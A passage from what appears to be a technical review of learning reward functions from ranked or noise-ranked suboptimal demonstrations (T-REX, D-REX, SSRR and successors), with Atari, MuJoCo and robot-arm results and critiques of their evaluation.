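| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −2.0 | −6 | −15.6 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 32,345.8 | 800 | 627.0 | 0 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 600 | 373.3 | 0 | 0 |
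| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 600 | 332.9 | 370.2 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The most convincing gains are in Breakout and Enduro, where T-REX scored about seven times as much as the best demonstration. The gain in Q\*bert is far larger, but it came from one repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. In Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, T-REX's −2.0 is still a loss, and the policy reached that score by prolonging games.

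In Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. T-REX scored zero, although its best demonstration had scored 13,235. The reward network had apparently learned something about the game, since the frame it rated lowest shows a bomb killing the player's character, but a low reward for dying isn't enough to teach a policy how to get through the maze.

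Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, attribute such failures partly to comparing snippets. In a long game with several subtasks, one snippet may show the player digging and another a rescue, and even a person would struggle to rank them. Their method therefore compares whole games, keeping one state in every 40, and discards any pair in which the ranking contradicts the final score. They tested it on a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of boats, with rankings from D-REX's noise method. They held back the better games from training, and the learned reward predicted their scores more accurately than D-REX did.

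Crowley and colleagues also played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and tying one. However, the boats ran a cloned policy, so these games didn't test the learned reward. It remains unclear how well a policy trained on that reward would play.

### Extrapolation plots

Brown and colleagues also plotted predicted returns against true returns for many trajectories, including some far better than any demonstration. The learned reward still ranks these better trajectories correctly if the points keep rising beyond the best demonstration instead of flattening or scattering.

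The plots showed good extrapolation for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and a weaker correlation for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. Among the robots, Ant had a weaker correlation than HalfCheetah and Hopper. In these experiments, the policy beat the best demonstration in every game with good extrapolation. A weaker correlation was less informative, since the policy scored zero in Hero but made a small gain in Pong and a very large one in Q\*bert.

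A good extrapolation plot doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) trained T-REX on robot trajectories ranked by a pretrained model's similarity scores. The predicted returns correlated well with the true ones in four of five tasks, but the resulting policies beat behavioural cloning in only two. The plot covers only the trajectories that someone has collected, and a policy optimising the learned reward may visit states that none of them contain. Reinforcement learning can also fail to find the behaviour that a sound reward favours.

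### People as demonstrators and judges

Checkpoints of a single agent differ mostly in skill, while people also differ in style and strategy. Brown and colleagues therefore used recordings of novices from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human play. For each of five games, they chose twelve recordings with different scores and ranked them by score.

| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
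|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

With human demonstrations, T-REX beat the best novice in three games and fell below the average novice in the other two, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. The failures again came in maze games, where, as in Hero, the player must balance several objectives, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. In Space Invaders, T-REX did about as well with novice demonstrations as with checkpoint demonstrations.

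In a second experiment, the researchers reused the checkpoint demonstrations and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to watch two videos side by side and pick the better performance. They collected six judgements per pair, took the majority, and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". This left 54 to 59 labelled pairs per game.

| Game | Pairs labelled correctly | T-REX with the workers' labels | T-REX with the true ranking |
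|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |

The paper's main text gives the workers' accuracy as 63 to 88 per cent, but its appendix lists 58.6 per cent for Enduro, not far above guessing. Brown and colleagues expect people who rank their own demonstrations to be more accurate, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. Even with these labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, and in a sixth, Pong, it beat the average but not the best.

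The workers' accuracy alone doesn't explain which games worked. They labelled 34 pairs correctly in both Beam Rider and Enduro, and got 20 wrong in Beam Rider and 24 in Enduro. Yet the errors did no harm in Beam Rider, while they ruined the result in Enduro. Which pairs are wrong probably matters as much as how many. If a judge confuses two equally weak demonstrations, the network learns little that is false, but if a judge ranks the worst demonstration above the best, the network learns to reward bad play. Enduro may also have been more fragile, since short snippets had failed there even with a perfect ranking.

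On Hopper, the researchers introduced errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the correct ranking of the nine stage 1 demonstrations, then counted how many of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX performed reasonably well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were wrong, which is five or six pairs. These errors were mild, because swapping neighbours mostly confuses runs of similar quality, and the experiment covered only one robot. The workers misordered more than 15 per cent of pairs in every Atari game except Breakout, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in four of those seven games.

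### The cost in comparisons

With twelve demonstrations per game, T-REX needs at most 66 comparisons, one for each pair, and a consistent judge could sort the demonstrations with about 30. Brown and colleagues compared this with the system in Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*. That system started from four to seven demonstrations, including the demonstrator's actions, and then used 3,400 comparisons while the policy trained. It beat its best demonstration in three of nine games, while T-REX did so in seven of eight.

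The saving in labels is real, but the two systems learned from demonstrations of very different quality. Brown and colleagues estimate that the demonstrations in the earlier work were on average 38 times better than those given to T-REX. In Seaquest, the best demonstration scored 101,120 for the earlier system and 600 for T-REX. T-REX beat its best demonstration with a score of 747, but 600 is far easier to beat than 101,120.

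Actual scores are a fairer basis for comparison. Of the seven games in both sets of results, T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and the earlier system scored higher in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. In Hero, the earlier system scored 35,000 and T-REX scored zero. A small set of ranked recordings therefore did about as well as thousands of comparisons in some games and much worse in others. The comparisons also differ in size, because a judge must assess two entire games for each of the 66.

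### Tests by other researchers

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) reran T-REX as a baseline for their own method. For each of five simulated tasks, they collected 100 demonstrations from a partly trained PPO policy, and for the Lunar Lander game they also recorded non-experts playing with a game controller. They gave T-REX four levels of quality instead of a full ranking. They ran it both in its original form and with a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the lander's angle and speed.

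| Task | Worst demonstration | Average | Best | T-REX | T-REX with hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 10 | 76 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar Lander | −196 | 112 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 6 | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | −83 | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 18 | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar Lander, human | −419 | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

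These results are much weaker than the 2019 results. The original T-REX beat the average demonstration in three of six cases, and it beat the best demonstration only on Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole. On Lunar Lander, it did worse than the worst human demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues' test of T-REX was harder in several ways. They kept their best demonstrations, some of which were very good, while Brown and colleagues had left out any above a low level of performance. Shah and colleagues also averaged over three training runs instead of taking the best, and used nearly the same settings for every task. Because they were developing a rival method, they had less reason to tune T-REX. Still, a method meant for real tasks has to work without a true reward to tune it against.

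The hand-picked features raised the score in every case except Cartpole, where it was already near its maximum. Since the demonstrations were the same, at least part of the problem was what the network learned from raw states. With good features, T-REX even beat the best HalfCheetah demonstration. But such features are a form of prior knowledge, which T-REX was supposed to make unnecessary.

*TROFI*, which labels stored data with a T-REX reward and trains the policy only on that data, had better results. The games company Electronic Arts, which developed the method, ranked trajectories by their true returns and tested it on twelve standard MuJoCo datasets and one from a 3D city game. Across all thirteen, the learned reward gave a total score of 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the true reward and 616.4 for behavioural cloning.

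The learned rewards' lead over the true reward depends on the developers having reported, for each dataset, whichever share of ranked trajectories (100, 50, 10 or 5 per cent) worked best. If the same share is used for all twelve MuJoCo datasets, the totals range from about 960 to 987, slightly below the true reward's 992. That is still a strong result, particularly as ranking 5 per cent of the trajectories, which was ten trajectories for one Hopper dataset, did as well as ranking all of them.

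In the 3D game, TROFI scored 34.5, behavioural cloning 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1. Almost any objective would have scored about as well, so the game adds little evidence. The scores differed more on the Hopper data from a half-trained policy, where cloning scored 30.0, the true reward 59.3 and TROFI 80.3. TROFI's developers think a learned reward can beat the true one because future rewards are easier to predict from it. On HalfCheetah, they rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, and the policy improved.

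### Robot arms

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) tested T-REX on a real UR5e arm, which had to pick up a bottle, carry it around an obstacle and put it on a platform. The demonstrations ranged from near-optimal runs to collisions, and only 5 per cent were ranked. T-REX performed poorly on the arm and on three simulated tasks, as did the other ranking-based methods. The researchers suggest that there were too few rankings to learn a reward that generalises across the states the robot visits.

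TROFI worked with the same percentage, but its policy also learns from the unranked trajectories and is penalised for straying from them. T-REX has no such penalty, so errors in its reward can lead the policy far from the demonstrations. The test also favoured the researchers' own method, which learned from all the demonstrations, including the near-optimal ones.

More recent work on real robots also learns from comparisons, but uses far more data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes in video and text, and it learns to predict how far a task has progressed in each frame and which of two videos completes the task better. Many of the comparisons paired a successful attempt with a failed one, so they needed no new human judgements.

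The comparisons helped the model order failed, mediocre and successful attempts on robots and scenes outside the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation, the model scored 0.31 with progress labels alone. Comparisons among successful demonstrations raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

Liang and colleagues then used the reward to train a real robot arm, starting from a general-purpose policy called π0. Success rose from 20 to 85 per cent on a one-stage task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20 to 70 per cent on a two-stage task, over 20 trials each. These are improvements on the starting policy. The training data already contained many successful demonstrations, so, unlike the Breakout and Hopper results for T-REX, the gains don't show that the reward extrapolates beyond the best demonstration.

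Two studies from October 2026 tested Robometer further. *Event2Reward* (2026) compared it with a newer reward model on six tasks with real Franka arms. After 30 minutes of training, policies that used Robometer succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time on precise insertion tasks and 81.7 per cent on other manipulation tasks. Policies that used the newer model succeeded 60.0 and 90.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

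*CriticHack* (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes that Robometer's reward produces by testing policies on a real Franka arm, some optimised for that reward and others for a reward based on completing the task. Each of the 120 rounds had one trial of each kind of policy. Only the Robometer policy handled the wrong object in 26 rounds, and only the completion policy did in 9. Liang and colleagues had seen the opposite on their own arm, where training with Robometer taught the policy to stop moving the wrong object.

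## Can added noise take the place of human rankings?

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, which isn't always possible. It may be unclear how good some old recordings are, or they may be too similar in quality to rank. D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published later in 2019, generates the ranking automatically. It learns to imitate the demonstrator, adds known amounts of noise to the imitation, and ranks the trajectories produced with less noise higher.

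### From a clone to a reward

D-REX first uses behavioural cloning to learn a policy from the unranked demonstrations. It then runs this clone many times at several *noise levels*. At noise level $\epsilon$, it replaces each action with a uniformly random one with probability $\epsilon$, so the clone acts undisturbed at level 0 and completely at random at level 1.

Every trajectory from a lower noise level ranks above every trajectory from a higher one, and trajectories from the same level count as equal. The remaining steps follow T-REX. A reward network trains on pairs of snippets from the ranked trajectories, and PPO then trains a policy to maximise the frozen reward.

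| Setting | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data | 1,000 steps | 10 demonstrations |
| Noise levels | 20, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95 | 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 |
| Runs at each level | 5 | 20 |
| Ranked trajectories | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs of snippets | 5,000 for each of three networks | 40,000 |
| Snippet length | up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames |
| PPO training | 1 million steps | 50 million frames |

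The hundred Atari trajectories form 4,000 ranked pairs, 20 × 20 for each of the ten pairs of noise levels. T-REX had 66 pairs from its twelve demonstrations. Producing the extra pairs takes computer time but no human attention.

Brown and colleagues set the lowest Atari level at 0.02 because a clone without any noise often gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after missing one, and a clone that always makes the same choice may never do it. (They also added a few runs in which the player does nothing, and ranked these last.)

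To learn its reward, D-REX, unlike T-REX, needs the demonstrator's actions for cloning and access to the environment for the noisy runs. On the *D-REX Project Page*, the researchers imagine a robot that has downloaded YouTube videos of a task without knowing how good they are. The published version of D-REX couldn't use these videos because they don't record the actions. The researchers suggest replacing cloning with a method that imitates from observation alone, and they describe the other steps as equally replaceable.

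Letting a real robot act at random can also be dangerous. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) avoids this by running the noisy clone inside a learned model of the environment. It also ranks the human demonstrations above everything the clone produces. This ranking is usually right, although the Q\*bert clone in Brown and colleagues' experiments beat the best demonstration.

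Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, used noisy runs to teach a real robot arm a table tennis stroke. They couldn't replace the arm's speed commands with random ones, so they added between zero and eight random disturbances to a stroke. The strokes got clearly worse as they added more disturbances.

### What the noise reveals

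The best trajectories in a D-REX ranking come from the clone, which usually does about as well as the average demonstration or somewhat worse. The reward network therefore has few examples of the behaviour it is meant to produce, but it can learn how a run changes as the noise rises.

Suppose a clone of the clumsy runner makes 20-second runs at three noise levels, with these averages:

| Feature of the run | Noise 0 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Learned weight |
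|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres covered | 6 | 3 | 0 | positive |
| Seconds on the floor | 2 | 9 | 17 | negative |
| Seconds in bright light | 20 | 20 | 20 | near zero |
| Strides with a dragging foot | 10 | 4 | 0 | positive |

If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a training step on a pair of runs changes each weight in proportion to how much the runs differ in that feature. The weight on distance rises because the cleaner run covers more ground, and the weight on floor time falls because the noisier run spends longer on the floor. The light is the same at every noise level, so the comparisons don't change its weight. In the MuJoCo experiments, Brown and colleagues also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which would shrink an unused weight towards zero.

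Earlier IRL methods had compared demonstrations with random or slightly perturbed trajectories. Brown and colleagues describe these methods as special cases of D-REX with a single noise level and hand-picked features. Adding intermediate noise levels makes the task harder, because a reward that only detected fully random play could separate it from the clone but couldn't rank noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 correctly.

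The last row of the table is a problem for D-REX because the clone has learned to drag its foot and noise disrupts the habit. Dragging is therefore most common in the top-ranked runs, and D-REX treats it as intentional. A person ranking real runs could put those with less dragging first. Even if every demonstration contained the same amount of dragging, it would not affect the reward T-REX learns, whereas D-REX would still reward it.

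Random noise models occasional stumbles better than it models bad habits. *Imitating the Imperfect* calls such non-random faults structured suboptimality. Its method learns from differences in skill between several real demonstrators instead of generating worse behaviour, so it needs more than one demonstrator, while D-REX can work with a single recording. D-REX may still improve on a runner with a bad habit if the reward for speed outweighs the reward for dragging.

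### Counting the wrong actions

The ranking is correct only if the clone's true return falls as the noise rises. To support this assumption, Brown and colleagues count actions. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability $b$ in every state, and that only one action is best. At noise level $\epsilon$, the clone gets to act with probability $1 - \epsilon$. When a random action takes its place, that action is almost never the best one, provided there are many to choose from. The share of non-optimal actions is then about

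$$p_\epsilon \approx 1 - b(1 - \epsilon).$$

For a clone with $b = 0.6$ and a run of 1,000 steps, the expected numbers are:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-optimal actions | 400 | 550 | 700 | 850 | 1,000 |

Chance rarely changes this order over a whole run. At noise level 0.25, the number of non-optimal actions has a standard deviation of about 16, while the average number at the next level differs by 150.

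Short snippets from neighbouring levels are much less reliable. Over 50 steps, the same formula gives 27.5 non-optimal actions at level 0.25 and 29 at level 0.3, and the snippet with less noise would contain more bad actions about a third of the time. If the second level is 0.55 instead, this happens only about 2 per cent of the time. In the MuJoCo experiments, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, and they report that this made training more stable by removing wrong labels. (The robots' actions are continuous, so the formula is only a rough guide there.)

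Some Atari games offer only a handful of actions, and then a random choice is sometimes the best one. With $k$ actions, the exact share is

$$p_\epsilon = (1-b)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{k-1}{k},$$

which rises by $b - 1/k$ as $\epsilon$ goes from 0 to 1. With four actions and $b = 0.6$, the count goes from 400 to 750. If the clone finds the best action only a quarter of the time, the count stays at 750 whatever the noise level, and the ranking is meaningless.

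All of this concerns the number of bad actions, which may have little to do with the return. A hundred wrong actions on open ground may not lower the return, but one at the edge of a cliff can end the run. Noise can even raise the return, as it does for the stuck Breakout clone, where an occasional random action gets the game going again. The calculation also treats states as independent, although a robot that has just stumbled is more likely to stumble again.

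Brown and colleagues address that last point with a bound on compounding errors. If $\pi_\epsilon$ is the clone at noise level $\epsilon$, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $T$ is the number of steps, then

$$J(\pi_\epsilon) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\big(1 - b(1-\epsilon)\big).$$

The D-REX paper takes this inequality to prove that the clone falls further behind the expert as noise increases. The inequality comes from a theorem in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, where $J$ is the total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1. The factor $T^2$ reflects the worst case, in which one early mistake takes the learner into unfamiliar states and it keeps making mistakes until the end. If $J$ meant return, as it does elsewhere in the D-REX paper, the inequality would be trivially true for an optimal expert, because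 no policy can have a higher return than the optimal one.

As a limit on cost, the bound is too loose to support the ranking. With $b = 0.6$ and 1,000 steps, it allows an extra cost of 400,000 at noise level 0 and 1,000,000 at level 1, but a run of 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000. The bound rises with the noise, but the actual cost could stay flat or fall and still satisfy it. The case for the noise ranking therefore depends on experiments. When Brown and colleagues ran their clones at each noise level, the average return fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

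### Scores on nine tasks

The next table compares D-REX with the best demonstration and GAIL. The researchers trained three policies with each method and report the best policy's average return over 20 trials. The last column gives D-REX's gain or loss as a percentage of the best demonstration's return.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | D-REX against the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
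| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 2,700.2 | +77% |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 85.2 | +418% |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 1,778.0 | +226% |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 94.7 | 0.3 | +61% |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 247.9 | 62.4 | +85% |
| Pong | 14.0 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −168% |
| Q\*bert | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 737.5 | +2,552% |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 801.0 | 554.0 | +11% |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 364.8 | +21% |

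D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. HalfCheetah is perhaps the most impressive result, because D-REX had only one demonstration and the clone's return was negative. The reward learned from the clone's noisy runs still led to a return five times the demonstration's, so a clone's decline under added noise can evidently be informative even when the clone is poor.

GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper, where the standard deviation of D-REX's returns was 1,574, larger than its lead over the best demonstration. The Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

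Brown and colleagues report that D-REX gains an average of 39 per cent over the best demonstration on Atari, leaving out Q\*bert. The average includes +226 per cent on Beam Rider and −168 per cent on Pong, with the other four games between +11 and +85. A percentage makes little sense for Pong because its scores can be negative. If the best demonstration had won by one point instead of fourteen, the same D-REX score would count as a loss of 1,050 per cent. Without Pong, the average gain is 81 per cent. The median of the six games is 41 per cent, so the published average happens to be close to a typical result.

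D-REX failed at Pong, where its policy lost by 9.5 points even though the clone and the average demonstration both won. The noise ranking doesn't seem to be at fault, since adding noise lowered the clone's score in Pong as in the other games, so a sound ranking can still produce a reward that makes the policy play worse.

These scores also allow a rough comparison with human judgement. D-REX outscored T-REX trained on the Mechanical Turk workers' labels in five of the seven games, all except Breakout and Q\*bert. Against T-REX with the true ranking, D-REX won only in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. D-REX had an advantage because its best demonstration was better than T-REX's in all seven games. On this evidence, noise can replace the rankings of paid workers, but a perfect ranking is probably still worth having. The comparison doesn't include Hero, the maze game in which T-REX scored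 zero, because Brown and colleagues didn't test D-REX on it.

For the Atari games, the researchers also report the lowest score in any trial:

| Game | D-REX | Worst demonstration | GAIL | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,916 | 900 | 352 | 528 |
| Breakout | 62 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| Enduro | 152 | 37 | 13 | 35 |
| Pong | −21 | −5 | −14 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 7,675 | 575 | 350 | 650 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 320 | 260 | 280 |
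| Space Invaders | 575 | 190 | 235 | 120 |

D-REX's worst trial beat the worst demonstration in every game but Pong. In five games it also beat the best demonstration, so the high averages in those games don't depend on a few lucky trials. Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX can learn safer policies than the demonstrator's. The evidence for this is weaker because the figures come from the best of three training runs, and someone without access to the true reward wouldn't know which run to choose.

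Chen and colleagues reran D-REX on three robots as a baseline for their own method, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. D-REX beat the best demonstration on all three, scoring 1,619 against 1,085 on HalfCheetah, 1,574 against 1,253 on Hopper, and 2,185 against 1,202 on Ant. This is useful confirmation because the researchers had no incentive to favour D-REX. But they too used the true reward to choose among learned reward functions, training five for each robot and optimising the one that correlated best with it.

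### Where the ranking should fail

The main condition, which Brown and colleagues state, is that the clone must be clearly better than random play. Otherwise, adding noise doesn't make its play worse, and the ranking labels are arbitrary.

In a complicated task, cloning may not produce a competent player. Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games of capture the flag in which a person played against a scripted opponent and won 47. A clone trained on low-level actions, such as steering left or right, won 2 games out of 100 against the same opponent. A second clone, with the same network and trained on the same games, chose between ready-made tactics such as "attack" and "guard" and won 99. This clone was good enough that adding noise to its choice of tactic could make it play worse, although somebody had to write the tactics first. Even so, the reward that D-REX learned from the noisy runs fluctuated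 too much during a game to show clearly when a team gained or lost ground. Crowley and colleagues' own method used the same clone, but needed further changes to the reward training to follow the game well.

The reward correlations that Chen and colleagues measured also suggest that the clone is part of the problem. On Hopper, the correlation between D-REX's learned reward and the true one averaged −0.023 over five attempts, or essentially none. (They had switched off the rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls, because under that rule even a constant reward looks accurate.) When they took the noisy runs from a policy trained with adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL, the average rose to 0.797. Their own method also failed on the clone's runs, with a correlation of −0.050, so the problem was probably the runs rather than how D-REX learns from them. But changing the starting policy doesn't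 always help. On Ant, the same change lowered D-REX's correlation from 0.621 to 0.335.

The ranking should also fail where random actions do little harm. On a large ship, a few seconds of random rudder movements to the left and right would mostly cancel out and barely change the arrival time. D-REX would still label the voyage without noise as better. The reward network could fit those labels by detecting the small wobbles that noise leaves in the ship's path, and the optimised policy would then steer very smoothly without reaching port any sooner.

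## How well does the amount of noise predict performance?

D-REX uses noise levels only to rank trajectories. Its loss treats an increase from no noise to 1 per cent the same as an increase from no noise to 50 per cent, although 1 per cent might shorten the clumsy runner's distance by a few centimetres and 50 per cent might halve it. Chen and colleagues object that this discards useful information and distorts the learned reward. In their alternative, the learner estimates how steeply performance falls as noise rises and fits the reward to that curve.

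### The midpoint result

Take three trajectories with noise levels $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2 < \epsilon_3$ and learned returns $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$. Hold the two outer returns fixed, say at 6 and 0. The middle return appears in two of the three pairs, so the part of the pairwise loss that depends on it is

$$\mathcal{L}(J_2) = \log\big(1 + e^{J_2 - J_1}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{J_3 - J_2}\big).$$

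This function is convex, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(J_2 - J_1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(J_3 - J_2)}} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; J_2 - J_1 = J_3 - J_2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; J_2 = \frac{J_1 + J_3}{2}.$$

The noise levels don't affect which return the loss favours for the middle run. That return is 3 whether the run had 50 per cent noise or 1 per cent, even though a runner with 1 per cent random actions would probably still cover nearly 6 metres.

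The algebra is right, but it probably overstates the damage because it assumes that training can set the three returns freely. A reward network computes returns from states, and with 1 per cent noise the runner passes through almost the same states as with none, so the network can hardly give the two runs very different returns. Brown and colleagues also required MuJoCo pairs to differ in noise by at least 0.3, which would exclude the pair of 0 and 1 per cent.

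To find the real relationship, Chen and colleagues trained agents to convergence on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, then measured their true returns at 5 noise levels on Atari and 20 on MuJoCo. The curves varied with the task and the policy, but a four-parameter sigmoid described them well:

$$f(\epsilon) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\epsilon - x_0)}} + y_0.$$

Here $c$ sets the height of the drop, $y_0$ its vertical position, $x_0$ the noise level at which it is steepest, and $k$ how steep it is. Such a curve can represent a policy whose performance changes little at low noise, falls sharply over a middle range, and then declines little further. The sigmoid's mean $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.996. Under D-REX's assumption, the mean was 0.812, and $R^2$ varied much more from case to case.

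The sigmoid's close fit on Atari is weaker evidence for that shape than it looks, because a curve with four free parameters can pass close to almost any five points that fall smoothly. The measurements also used fully trained agents and true returns. A learner with poor demonstrations has neither, so it must estimate the curve another way.

### Regressing the reward onto a curve

Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) gets its estimate from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a second network, the discriminator. AIRL's discriminator contains a reward function $\tilde{R}$ that researchers can extract afterwards:

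$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{\tilde{R}(s,a)}}{e^{\tilde{R}(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

SSRR runs the AIRL policy at many noise levels and scores each run with $\tilde{R}$. The scores are erratic, so it fits a sigmoid $f$ to them and discards the individual values. It then trains a new reward $\hat{R}$ so that the total over each run matches the curve at that run's noise level:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \hat{R}(s_t, a_t) - f(\epsilon_\tau)\Big)^2\Big].$$

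In practice the training examples are snippets of 50 to 500 steps, and the target is scaled to the snippet's share of the run, so a 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step run has a tenth of the run's target. Unlike a ranking loss, this squared error determines the reward's scale, but that scale comes from $\tilde{R}$, not from the demonstrator's true reward.

SSRR's initial reward, $\tilde{R}$, also comes from the same flawed demonstrations, so a runner's dragging foot can raise the score. SSRR uses $\tilde{R}$ only to estimate the overall shape of the decline in performance as noise increases, which requires less accuracy than judging single states. But if noise disrupts the dragging, the new reward will still be higher for dragging, as D-REX's would.

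AIRL's scores are least reliable on noisy runs because its discriminator trains only on the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour. Chen and colleagues address this with Noisy-AIRL, which adds random actions to some of the policy's runs during training, at noise levels up to 0.25, so that the discriminator also trains on the states those actions lead to. It weights each noisy sample by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_\epsilon(a \mid s)$, the action's probability without noise divided by its probability with noise, so actions the policy would rarely take without noise get little weight.

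The table gives the average correlation between learned and true returns over five attempts.

| Robot | SSRR with AIRL | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | D-REX's loss with AIRL | D-REX's loss with Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.895 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 0.813 | 0.940 | 0.797 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 0.615 | 0.970 | 0.335 | 0.199 |

With ordinary AIRL runs, regression beat ranking by only about 0.02 on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Noisy-AIRL improved SSRR on all three robots, most on Ant, where ranking the same runs gave a poor reward.

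Policies trained on SSRR's rewards returned 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. SSRR's return was more than two and a half times that of the best demonstration on every robot. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose which learned reward to optimise, both for SSRR and for their D-REX baseline.

Chen and colleagues also tested SSRR on a real task, the table tennis stroke. A person guided a Sawyer robot arm by hand through five topspin strokes, which were slow and only narrowly cleared the net. The SSRR policy returned the ball 32 per cent faster on average than the demonstrations. The ball's downward acceleration, which depends on gravity and drag as well as spin, rose by 14 per cent, and they estimated that spin rose by 40 per cent. The SSRR policy's stroke succeeded 75 per cent of the time, against 20 per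 cent for the AIRL policy. But the speed and spin figures come from ten successful strokes, and there is no success rate for the person. Since hitting the ball harder usually makes a miss more likely, it isn't clear that the robot played better than the person overall.

### Does the shape of the curve matter?

In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested which steps SSRR needs. One of them, Scott Niekum, had also worked on D-REX. For each robot, they fixed one AIRL policy and reward and varied the curve. They averaged three runs instead of selecting one by its correlation with the true reward. They also tried curves they made up without fitting them to AIRL's scores.

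| Target curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,917 | 1,149 | 3,376 |
| Straight line | 2,447 | 821 | 4,947 |
| Quadratic | 1,630 | 775 | 2,521 |
| Exponential | 2,529 | 476 | 2,046 |

The highest return on HalfCheetah came from the line $f(\epsilon) = 1 - \epsilon$, which contains no information about the robot. Each curve had only three runs, with standard errors of up to 1,200 points, so their order means little. But the fitted sigmoid has no visible advantage, which weakens the case for measuring the curve.

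The three HalfCheetah runs with a fitted sigmoid returned 2,419, 1,727 and −699. The learned reward in the worst run had a correlation of 0.969 with the true reward, higher than the 0.955 in the best run. So choosing the run with the highest correlation wouldn't have found the best policy here, even with access to the true reward.

Removing the curve altogether did hurt performance. When Cui and colleagues regressed the new reward directly onto AIRL's raw scores, HalfCheetah's returns fell below −240 in all three runs, and Hopper's stayed just above 1,000, below the demonstrations' average of 1,130. They think the essential part is the constraint that noisier behaviour is worse. AIRL's own reward can rise or fall on unfamiliar states, while any falling curve makes the reward decline as behaviour becomes more random. They add that both tasks amount to running faster, which is probably easy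 to extrapolate.

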